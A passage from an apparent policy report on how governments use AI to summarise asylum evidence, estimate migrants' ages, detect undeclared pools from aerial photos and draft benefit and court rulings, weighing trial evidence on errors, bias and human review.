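Asylum Policy Search has a different weakness. Caseworkers need to know, for example, whether the police in a claimant's country protect women from violent relatives. The Home Office publishes notes that summarise such information from human rights groups, courts, journalists and other governments. The tool finds notes relevant to a caseworker's question and summarises them. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the tool produces summaries of summaries, and that the notes are slow to update.

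Repeated shortening can produce a misleading summary even when each round is fair. Suppose an original report found that police in the capital usually help women who report violence, but that officers in rural areas often turn away women who come without a male relative. The country note might shorten this to "police protection is generally available, though practice varies outside the capital", and the tool might shorten that to "police protection is generally available". A woman from a village would then have lost the one detail that supports her claim.

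GPT-4o is known to drop qualifications of this kind. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. GPT-4o was one of three models that stated findings more broadly than the original in 26 to 73% of cases, even when asked for accuracy. The study covered scientific texts rather than country notes, but both depend on statements about where and for whom something holds.

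The Home Office tested the policy tool between October and December 2024. The 50 caseworkers who used it logged 270 cases, and the 30 in a comparison group logged 214. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users said that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of the 39 people who answered the survey were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. But a tool can represent a note accurately even if the note is out of date or itself omits the detail about rural police. Somebody has to check the original reports to find such errors.

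The tool does give references, and the Home Office says that caseworkers need to open the full note before they rely on it. The references are an advantage over the version of the interview summariser tested in the pilot, because caseworkers can click through to read what the second round of shortening removed. They still can't see what was left out of the note itself, but that was also true before AI was introduced.

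Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied" in live use. In his inspectors' survey, 138 caseworkers rated the accuracy and relevance of the AI tools they had used, which for most of them meant this one. About half were positive, a third were neutral and 15% were negative. On productivity, 40% said the tools had helped and 28% said they had not. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, neither of which is approved for this work, in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with those instances.

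In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists and the country information team were still testing the policy tool. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The interview summariser has had 203 checks, but Open Rights Group found no equivalent for the text that the policy tool generates.

### Other agencies and newer models

In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had its staff and Llama 2, a language model from Meta, summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. The human summaries earned 81% of the available marks and the AI summaries 47%, according to ASIC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Document Summarisation Proof of Concept* (2024). The model was poor at finding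 the passages that mentioned ASIC and giving their page numbers, and it often missed context. Assessors thought such summaries could create extra work, because staff would have to go back to the originals.

The trial was very small, with only five documents, and Llama 2 was already behind the best models of its day. Its design was still better than the Home Office's in one respect, because the assessors judged whether each summary contained what the agency needed. The Home Office asked whether users liked the summaries and whether their decisions passed a quality check.

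Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa, the agency's new AI assistant, had cited studies that did not exist. They could discover this by looking up the citations, but if Elsa had left a real study out of a summary, there would have been no citation to look up. The public complaints about fabrication are therefore weak evidence that Elsa fabricated studies more often than it omitted them.

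In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn transcripts of medical consultations into clinical notes, a task close to summarising an asylum interview. Clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence, counting both fabrications and omissions. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. A fabrication was more likely to be serious than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 serious omissions and 84 serious fabrications. Better instructions to the model reduced the errors considerably, in some set-ups to below the rates that earlier research had found in notes written by people.

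Engineers can also have a second model look for what the first one left out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) tested a simple form of this ability by giving models a document and a copy with some parts deleted, then asking which parts were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, scored about 70% on a measure that combines precision and recall, on documents much shorter than Ruth Keller's medical file. Finding omissions in a summary is harder in one way, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out and the checker has to judge which omissions matter.

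These results and the Home Office's come from models that are now at least one generation old. Current models handle long documents far better than GPT-4o, so the 22% rate on the Home Office's form should not be taken as typical of them. Omissions may be slower to disappear than other errors, though. Illingworth informally tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and reports that the factual errors had gone but the omissions remained. The test did not cover summaries.

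Even a better model could not pick out the facts that matter without instructions from the agency. The importance of the warrant on page 41 depends on the legal test for asylum, just as the importance of the physical therapist's note in Ruth's file depends on which of Social Security's five questions is still open. Open Rights Group asked the Home Office for the instructions it gives its summariser, and the department refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool is set up to look for evidence of future risk or just to retell the story in order.

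An agency can also avoid some of the problem by choosing a tool that shows officials the original evidence. Social Security's IMAGEN, for example, highlights passages in the medical records. An examiner may still skip a page without highlights, but anyone who opens page 640 will find the therapist's own words. The Home Office could have its summariser link each statement to the transcript and list the pages the summary does not draw on, which would give Yusuf's caseworker a reason to open page 41.

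## When can an AI reading of an image settle a question of fact?

How far an agency can rely on AI to read images depends largely on whether officials can check the answer against something other than the image. A tax inspector who doubts that a blue rectangle in an aerial photograph is a swimming pool can look again or ask the owner. An immigration officer who doubts an AI's estimate of someone's age can also look at the photograph, but nobody can reliably tell from a face whether a person is 17 or 20.

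### From a picture to a finding

A digital photograph is a grid of dots, each stored as numbers for colour and brightness. An image model uses those numbers to calculate a shorter list of numbers that reflects patterns such as edges and textures, then turns that list into a score. The score might be an estimated age of 18.4, or 0.83 for the presence of a pool. Developers train the model on images for which they already know the answer, rather than writing rules about wrinkles or the colour of water.

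The agency then chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a finding. After a hurricane, for example, officials could count a house as destroyed if it scores above 0.5, or only if it scores above 0.9. The second rule produces a shorter list of destroyed houses from the same photographs and model. Officials can treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a house is destroyed only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten houses with that score really are.

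The effect of a threshold is clearest in age estimation. Suppose that Mariam, a 17-year-old from Guinea, arrives in England in a small boat without papers. Suppose also that the software's estimates are right on average and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within three years of the true age. The best real systems perform about this well. The UK Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (2026) puts their error at around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. If this is an average error and the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 3.1 years.

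With a cutoff of 18, the software classes Mariam, who is 17, as an adult if it overestimates her age by a year or more, which happens 37% of the time. With a cutoff of 21, it has to overestimate her age by at least four years, which happens 9% of the time. But most 20-year-olds also fall below a cutoff of 21, and a person then has to assess them some other way.

| Line | 17-year-olds classed as adults | 20-year-olds who fall below the line |
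|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% |
| 21 | 9% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% |

Shops and websites commonly set the age threshold at 25, because a 20-year-old customer who falls below it can show a driving licence. At the border, most people whose age is in doubt have no documents, so a high threshold means many more full assessments by social workers.

The reliability of an "adult" result also depends on who takes the test. Moving the line from 18 to 21 cuts Mariam's risk by three-quarters. But if equal numbers of 17-year-olds and 20-year-olds took the test, the share of "adult" results that belonged to children would fall only from about a third to about a fifth.

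### Age estimates at the UK border

In the year to March 2026, 6,420 asylum claimants in the UK, about 7% of the total, had their age assessed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Immigration officers make the first decision, often soon after a boat lands. They may treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. If they doubt the claim but that standard isn't met, they treat the person as a child, and a local authority investigates further. A wrong "adult" decision can put a child in adult accommodation or in detention. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that the child can't appeal and can only ask a court for judicial review.

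The software is not yet in use. A minister told the UK Parliament in July 2025 that it could be fully integrated during 2026, but the Home Office now plans to test it throughout 2026 and introduce it at the border in 2027. Officers would use it only when they doubt a claimed age, and would still make the decision themselves. The guide explains how a safety margin works but does not commit the department to a particular cut-off.

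Officers make many mistakes when they judge age without AI. From July to December 2025 they judged 1,885 people to be adults, and 17% later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Only some of the 1,885 went on to a full assessment, so the true share may be higher. In an earlier sample examined by the borders inspectorate, local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. The share among everyone treated as an adult is probably lower, because actual adults have less reason to pursue a second assessment.

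The most detailed public figures on the software come from Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025. The department had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. Even the best supplier's software estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group in age assessments in 2025.

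The report does not make clear whether the best supplier was Cognitec, the German company that the Home Office has since chosen. Lighthouse Reports therefore also analysed Cognitec's results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software on photographs from American immigration offices and border crossings. With the line at 18, Cognitec's software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in good office photographs, and more than two-thirds in the poorer border photographs. (Jha attributes the second figure to the leaked report, but it comes from the NIST data.)

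If the software puts more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds above 18, its typical estimate for them is more than two years too high. Raising the cutoff helps less when the software overestimates ages like this. With the same three-year spread as in Mariam's example, a cutoff of 21 would still class more than a quarter of those 16-year-olds as adults, compared with about 5% if the estimates were right on average.

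These figures don't show whether officers or the software make more mistakes, because the 17% is a share of the people officers judged to be adults and the two-thirds is a share of 16-year-olds. About 326 children were among those 1,885 people. If officers correctly recognised another 3,000 children in the same months, they misjudged about one child in ten, but if they recognised only 300, they misjudged about half. Officers also apply a stricter test than "over 18". A fair comparison would run the software on the same people with an age threshold well above 18.

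The rule for combining the two judgements may matter more than the accuracy of either. Suppose two officers think Mariam is clearly an adult, but the department also requires an estimate above 25 before it treats her as one. The software could then only protect her. It would block most of the officers' mistakes, but not all, because a face that looks old to two officers may also get a high estimate. If the officers were instead inclined to treat her as a child, but changed their minds after seeing an estimate of 22, the same software would have added a mistake. The UK Home Office describes the tool as a way for officers to "test their judgement", which allows both uses. It told Lighthouse Reports that it will always treat people as children in cases of uncertainty, but an officer who sees an estimate of 22 may no longer feel uncertain.

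### Swimming pools from the air

French homeowners pay more property tax if they have a swimming pool, and many don't declare one. Tax officials used to find undeclared pools and buildings through expensive visits. Since 2021 they have used Foncier innovant, a system that analyses aerial photographs. The national mapping institute photographs the whole country every three years at a resolution of 25 centimetres, so an eight-by-four-metre pool covers about 500 pixels. Software outlines likely pools and compares them with owners' declarations. An official then checks every mismatch before the tax office contacts anyone.

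The French tax authority uses software to find taxable pools in images. More than 60% of the automatic detections are false, according to a 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The software mistakes tarpaulins and solar panels for pools, and it sometimes assigns a real pool to a neighbour whose house is closer to it. The tax authority deliberately accepted this error rate because a stricter setting would have missed taxable pools. Only a survey on the ground could measure how much the chosen setting increases the share of taxable pools found.

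This is a sensible use of an inaccurate tool because the official can usually recognise a tarpaulin in seconds, and the false detection then does not affect the homeowner.

Even a clear image can't always settle the legal question. A pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and the owner can't move it without demolishing it, but an aerial photograph may not show whether it meets these conditions. In their report, members of parliament concluded that officials often need to hear from the owner as well as look at the image.

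The first trial, in nine of France's roughly 100 departments, found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million. The system was then extended to the rest of mainland France, and by June 2023 the tax office had contacted more than 120,000 owners. The tax office is now using the programme to look for other buildings, and the last third of departments are due to be covered in 2026. It is targeting verandas and garden sheds and aims to recover about €100 million, according to The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions*. An official still has to check each case before the tax office acts.

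The work of the land surveyors who maintain the property map is changing more. The next phase updates the map itself from aerial photographs instead of measurements on the ground, and unions fear that surveyors will mostly check software output on a screen and lose their expertise. Full-time surveyor posts fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025. Much of that decline came before the software, so the software can't be the main cause, but the decline leaves fewer people who could notice when the map is wrong.

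### Intelligence that no analyst has touched

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images for the US military and government, has gone further than the French tax office. Its analysts used to search the images for vehicles, buildings and unusual activity and write up what they found. Software called Maven now detects and identifies many of these objects. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in June 2025 that it was also circulating intelligence products that no person had worked on. Each one carries the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and a grid that shows whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the result.

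The label is useful because it lets a commander know that no analyst has looked at the picture, but it doesn't show how often reports produced by software are wrong. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that Maven's improved models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no figures. The public numbers are from 2017, which makes them far too old to judge today's models by. According to UAS Vision, an early version of Maven identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60% of the time in its first days in the Middle East and about 80% after software updates. NGA has started a pilot scheme to accredit models, which could produce the missing figures, though the agency may not publish them.

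Whitworth named targeting, warnings and the safety of navigation as areas where a person may need to double-check the software. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) reports that his successor, Michele Bredenkamp, said something similar in May 2026 when she announced a plan for an "AI first" agency: people will stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". She had told Congress in April that the agency's intake of data will more than triple by fiscal 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026). Unless the number of analysts grows as fast, people will look at a shrinking share of the images, and nobody will catch what the software misses in the rest.

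### Unfamiliar faces, roofs and cameras

An image model learns patterns from its training images that may not hold elsewhere. In much of mainland France, a blue rectangle beside a house is quite likely to be a pool, but some houses in the overseas departments have blue roofs. The French tax authority delayed using the system there until the end of 2024, partly to wait for recent photographs and partly so that developers could train the model not to mistake these roofs for pools. A union official on the island of Réunion also said, in ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*, that steep terrain makes distances in the photographs less exact.

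Officials noticed early that blue roofs were being mistaken for pools, because anyone can see the difference. Errors about age are much harder to notice. Blur, harsh light and a tilted head all change the numbers that the model calculates from a face, and so can exhaustion after a sea crossing. The leaked Home Office report describes photographs taken at first encounter as "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. Its testers couldn't tell whether the poor age estimates came mainly from the photographs or from the people's physical condition.

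A good overall score can hide such a failure. The test set of 2.5 million images included first-encounter photographs of only about 500 people. If the software had got all of those photographs wrong, its overall accuracy would hardly have changed, even though officers would use it on photographs taken in the same conditions.

More testing on asylum seekers would help, but testers need to know their true ages, and most people whose age is disputed have no documents. Testers can use a later assessment by social workers, but that is also an estimate. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a government study which found that a shortage of good, representative images is the main obstacle to better accuracy and fairness, and that the market is unlikely to fix the shortage alone.

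A higher threshold doesn't remove differences between groups. In the NIST data, with the threshold at 18, Cognitec's software was more than twice as likely to class a 16-year-old as an adult if the child was West African rather than Eastern European. With the threshold at 24, it was more than ten times as likely. The shape of the bell curve explains this. Suppose the estimates for one group of 16-year-olds centre on 18 and those for another on 16, both with a spread of three years. With the threshold at 18, the software misclassifies 50% of the first group and 25% of the second. With the threshold at 24, it misclassifies about 2.3% and 0.4%. The ratio grows from two to about six, but the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to about two. The higher threshold makes children in both groups much safer, but most of the remaining mistakes affect the first group.

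Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that all the algorithms in NIST's tests show such bias, that its own software's bias is low compared with that of similarly accurate software, and that the company is working to reduce it. Even if this is true, it doesn't help Mariam if officers rely on the estimate.

### What a person needs to contest the result

Suppose the software classifies Mariam as an adult, and the officers rely on this and tell her only the result. She can repeat that she is 17, but they already disbelieve that. She needs three things to give a better answer, whether or not the law entitles her to see them.

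With the photograph, her lawyer could check whether it is blurred, badly lit or of somebody else. The score would show how much the finding depends on where the line is set. In the worked example, a 17-year-old and a 20-year-old are about equally likely to get an estimate of 18.4, so that score is almost no evidence either way, although it counts as "adult" with the line at 18. A 20-year-old is about 17 times as likely as a 17-year-old to get an estimate of 27, so that score would be strong evidence against her.

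But the strength of that evidence depends on the error rate. If the software adds three years on average to faces from Mariam's region, the 20-year-old is only about six times as likely to get a 27. An average error rate for all faces would not reveal this regional error. Her lawyer needs the error rate for teenagers from West Africa photographed with the kind of camera the officers used.

A French homeowner is in a much stronger position than Mariam. The aerial photographs are public, so owners can look up their own gardens and point out if a "pool" is actually a tarpaulin. If the tax office still disagrees, the owner can invite an official to come and see. Mariam can ask for a full assessment by social workers, but that takes longer and can't establish her exact age either.

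The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing independently. Foxglove, the campaign group behind *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), complained in October that the Home Secretary was refusing to publish the official impact assessments. Mariam's lawyer will be unable to show how little an age estimate of 18.4 proves unless the department publishes error rates by age, region and type of photograph before the software is used at the border.

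## What changes when AI drafts the decision?

Summaries and image scores only inform a decision. Someone still has to write the decision and give reasons for it, and language models can now do that too. An official who receives a finished draft has less to write, but also loses the chance to discover flaws in their reasons by writing them out.

### What writing the reasons does for the writer

Suppose Teresa Vega, a hotel cook, quits her job and claims unemployment benefits. The state turns her down, and she appeals. At the hearing, she tells the referee, the official who decides unemployment appeals, that the hotel cut her hours from 38 a week to 22. Her manager says she walked out after an argument. People who quit can get benefits under state law only if they had a good reason and first gave the employer a chance to fix the problem.

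A referee who writes the ruling has to cite evidence for each part of that test. Teresa's payslips show that her hours were cut. But when the referee gets to whether the employer had a chance to fix the problem, there is no evidence to cite, because nobody at the hearing asked Teresa whether she had complained. The referee may have felt sure until then that she would lose, but now has to call both sides back and ask.

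If a language model drafts the ruling from the transcript, the referee might read that "the claimant did not make reasonable efforts to keep her job". The sentence fits the legal test and looks like the sentences around it, but nothing in the transcript supports it. To catch this, the referee has to notice that nobody asked about the claimant's efforts, which is harder than noticing that there is nothing to write on a blank line.

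A language model can also write a competent ruling for either side of a close case. A well-argued denial written by a person is some evidence that the person thought it through. A well-argued AI draft is weaker evidence of that, because the same model might have written an equally good approval. If the referee finds nothing wrong with the draft and signs it, Teresa gets a page of reasons even though nobody reasoned through her case to reach the result.

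Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, makes a similar argument about lawyers. He thinks they do their most important thinking when they start from a blank page, and that an AI draft is an unusually strong anchor (a first suggestion that pulls later judgements towards it) because it looks just like a lawyer's own work. This is an opinion column, not a study, on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers.

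### Templates and staff-written drafts

For decades, officials have signed decisions that other people helped write. Social Security judges have decision writers, and benefits offices have standard paragraphs for common situations. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues found that many unemployment adjudicators kept their own lists of questions, often in spreadsheets, to paste into new cases. These practices suggest that borrowed wording does not by itself make a decision bad.

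This reply is largely right about an AI tool that works like a Social Security decision writer, who starts from the judge's findings and can go back to the judge if a finding lacks support. Templates can even help expose gaps, since an empty section is easy to notice.

It is much less convincing when the AI drafts from the evidence and proposes the result. The official then reads the conclusion and its justification together, before forming a view. Engineers can reduce the danger by instructing the model to report missing evidence instead of glossing over it, and a good current model might well flag to Teresa's referee that nobody asked whether she complained. Human writers can also gloss over gaps, especially when a busy judge gives them little instruction.

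### Colorado's trial of AI-drafted questions

The most careful trial of AI drafting in a benefits office tested AI-drafted questions to the parties, not final decisions. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, a Colorado adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both of them. Magesh and colleagues worked with the state and the US Department of Labor to build a tool that drafts these questions. One language model suggested topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picked from the topics or added others, and a second model turned them into questions that the adjudicator could edit.

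Eight adjudicators used the tool on 200 real past claims, all from people who had quit. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. The researchers randomly chose who would start with the tool, and each adjudicator switched every week. Six quality reviewers and managers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. The pairs also included the questions that the state had originally sent and unedited questions from the model.

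The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It sped up some cases that were already quick, but in complex cases editing took up the time it saved. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 instead of 3.8, and decided to follow up in 87% of claims with or without it.

| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons |
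|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI vs adjudicator alone | No clear difference | 750 |
| Adjudicator with AI vs AI alone | Adjudicator with AI, clearly | 202 |
| AI alone vs original questions | AI 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone vs original questions | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 |

The AI's lead over the original questions is only suggestive, because a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two were equally good. The adjudicators, who had no AI help, also had a lead over the original questions, and theirs is much less likely to be due to chance.

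Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the tool beat the state's past work without helping the people who used it. The eight adjudicators, whom the state picked, may have been better than average. They may have had better conditions, with no backlog and all the facts on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). All three would also explain why the adjudicators did better than the state's past work even when they worked without AI.

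The researchers conclude from this that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions and would probably improve quality in practice. That goes a little too far, because reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. There is a better case for using the tool when an office is overwhelmed with claims, since the original questions came from adjudicators under that kind of pressure.

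The two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics did benefit from it, and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted drafts. Their work had been weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that AI may help less experienced staff and make decisions more consistent. But the study grouped adjudicators by what they thought of the tool, not by experience, and two people are too few to support a general rule.

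All eight said the tool was useful and six said they would use it regularly, but only four thought it saved time. If an agency had only asked its users, or only compared the AI's drafts with old ones, it would have reported that the tool was a success.

Adjudicators usually edited the AI's drafts rather than accepting them as written. Editing records show that they sent 22% unchanged and discarded 1%. Their edits improved the drafts, so they were clearly reading them, but almost every final text was still based on the AI's version.

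This doesn't show how officials would treat a drafted ruling, where a mistake can take away someone's benefits rather than waste a few days as a weak question does. A list of questions also makes the adjudicator less likely to become certain too early, because it reminds them what nobody knows yet. Such a tool might have prompted somebody to ask Teresa whether she had complained. The models were small enough to run on the state's own secure computers. Current models would probably write better questions, but asking a question would still be a different task from answering it.

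### Nevada's drafted rulings

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation developed a tool with Google that drafts decisions in unemployment appeals. It works from the hearing transcript and case documents, and a referee must approve the draft. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the software searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, then gives the results and the case materials to an existing model rather than one the state trained.

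Nevada officials have made large claims about the speed of the state's AI tool for unemployment appeals. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Carl Stanfield, chief information officer of the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, described the tool as already working. He said the AI needed two minutes and the referee another three to five to check for errors, in place of hours of work. The department's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, claims a cut in turnaround time of "up to 75%" and a significant improvement in consistency and equity, but provides no data for either.

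Probably no one measured these gains on live appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool had not launched by March 2026 because its accuracy had been too low. The same outlet had reported in 2025 that the department began using it in 2024. If the later account is right, the 2025 figures came from tests or estimates, and the tool can't have helped clear the backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, although Stanfield credited the project with doing so.

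In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both faults. By then the department had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million. It had also raised its estimate of the time a referee needs to check a draft to between 10 and 30 minutes.

With AI, each case takes 15 to 35 minutes, including five for the AI and 10 to 30 for a person to check its draft. The department says that a ruling without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours, so the tool saves little or no time on simple appeals and a great deal on complex ones. But 30 minutes is too short to check a complex appeal. A hearing can last five hours, and its transcript would take about three hours to read, assuming ordinary speaking and reading speeds.

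Nevada's referees can check a draft against memory because they conducted the hearing, as can asylum caseworkers who did their own interviews. But memory is less help with a question that nobody asked, and it fades if the draft arrives weeks later.

The contract with Google requires a success rate of 90%, meaning that state workers judge nine out of ten of the tool's decisions correct. An overall rate can hide a much higher error rate among one group of claimants. If 300 of 1,000 claimants should win their appeals, a tool that wrongly denied 100 of those 300 and made no other mistakes would reach 90%, even though it denied a third of the claimants who should have won. The department has not published separate rates for claimants who should win and claimants who should lose.

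Passing a test before launch doesn't guarantee that a tool will work well later, either. Ho and colleagues describe a model that Wisconsin built with Google during the pandemic. The model released held claims for payment when it scored them as likely to be valid, but it didn't write rulings. The state agency relied on its initial tests as evidence of the model's accuracy, but state auditors reported projected weekly error rates that ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% over six months. Nevada at least plans to have a committee check its tool every quarter after launch.

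By September 2026 the Nevada tool was apparently in use, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had reviewed how often it failed or how often referees trusted it too much. A legislative committee has approved her proposal for a bill on transparency and bias, which the legislature will take up in the session starting in February 2027. No published figures yet show how many drafts the referees change or how many of the resulting rulings are overturned on appeal.

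### Does a draft change the ruling?

To test directly whether an AI draft changes the decision, researchers could give officials the same file with a draft approval, a draft denial or no draft, and compare their rulings. Recent experiments with AI in courts have studied related questions instead.

In the largest experiment, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third got just the course. A district with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% above the average. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing, if anything, improved.

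This is strong evidence that AI can help judges get through more cases, but weaker evidence that the judges decided those cases correctly, because a litigant who receives a well-written ruling may be less likely to appeal even if it is wrong. The training also steered judges towards using AI to summarise and improve text, and away from having it write whole documents. The gains are therefore weak evidence about a system like Nevada's, where the AI writes the first draft of the ruling.

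Other evidence comes from risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed a widely used score's recommendations 70% of the time. They might have reached most of those decisions anyway, so this doesn't show that the score changed their minds. The review also describes frequent overrides in several other studies.

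Randomised trials can show whether a score influences judges' decisions or merely matches them. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarises two, with different results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, preliminary results showed little effect on judges' decisions. In Polk County, Iowa, judges who saw the score made more lenient decisions in some cases and harsher ones in others. Drafts could well have more influence than scores, because a draft also provides reasons, which a judge who sees only a score still has to find.

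If drafts do influence officials, any tendency in the model will spread to their rulings. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a popular language model on cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges. Its strict approach was closest to that of students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. In benefits claims, strictness might improve decisions where officials bend the rules for people they like, but worsen them where the law lets officials consider hardship.

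Models may also favour whoever argues best. Dr Suttle, an academic who worked on a study of AI judges, told Legal Futures that the effect of persuasion on the models' answers was "striking". Human judges can be persuaded too, but if Teresa comes to her hearing alone and the hotel sends a lawyer, a persuadable model may write the first draft of the ruling in the hotel's favour. The referee then has to argue against that draft on her behalf.

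Agencies can't count on the public to object if officials barely check AI drafts. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People thought a decision by an algorithm alone was less fair than one by a human. That gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. An agency could therefore gain most of the public trust that comes with human review even if its officials hardly read the drafts.

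AI assistance may work better when it doesn't include a draft decision. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students assess legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut assessment time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while the summary alone made no difference. Students who got both were slower than those who got only highlighting. The task was much simpler than deciding an appeal, but the results suggest that a tool can save time by pointing to evidence while leaving the conclusion to the reader.

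### Regulations and public comments

US agencies also have to give reasons when they make or repeal regulations. Typically, an agency publishes a proposal, invites public comment and then issues a final rule with an explanation that answers the significant objections. AI can help find rules to repeal, draft the proposal, sort the comments and write the answers. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 press report that Elon Musk was developing a tool to search more than 100,000 pages of federal regulations for outdated or legally vulnerable rules. By July 2026, concern was growing that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend, according to *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026).

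A court can strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency's explanation is inadequate. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that the belts wouldn't work well, but had not considered requiring airbags alone. An AI draft could easily have the same defect, because a model asked to justify a repeal may produce a persuasive case that never mentions the best alternative. The draft might also cite fabricated studies, though opponents could expose those quickly.

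When software sorts public comments, the risk is that it misses an objection the agency has to answer. Software is very good at grouping thousands of copies of the same letter, which saves staff a lot of dull work. But comments count for their substance, not their number, so one engineer's test data can matter more than 39,000 form letters. Suppose a proposal attracts 40,000 comments, and 60 of them raise objections that the agency has to answer. A sorting tool that finds 95% of those 60 would miss three. If one of the three concerns a central part of the rule, the agency's failure to answer it may be enough for a court to send the rule back.

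Opponents are also much more likely to find this kind of omission than an asylum seeker is to find a gap in a summary. The comments and the agency's explanation are usually both public, and the engineer knows what she wrote. Lawyers for an affected industry can use their own language model to look for objections the agency never answered.

Courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers think of later. They usually don't ask how officials arrived at those reasons, but in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The evidence showed that the official in charge had decided to add the question first, and his stated reason appeared contrived. Records of officials asking an AI for reasons to support a repeal they had already chosen could invite the same objection.

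None of this makes AI drafting unlawful in itself. Junior staff have long drafted rules for senior officials to sign, and a court has little reason to care who drafted an explanation that considers the alternatives and answers the objections. But Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI without evaluating it is likely to be arbitrary and capricious. Their argument is about benefits systems, but an agency that can't say how many comments its software misses would also have trouble showing that it considered them all.

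## Can AI take over the checking of other people's decisions?

A reviewer can check a decision for internal consistency, against the rules, or against the evidence. Software has done the first two for years, and they require only the decision and a rulebook. Checking against the evidence requires reading the whole file, which was 1,100 pages long in Ruth Keller's disability case, and language models have only recently made that practical for a machine.

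### How Insight checks a draft

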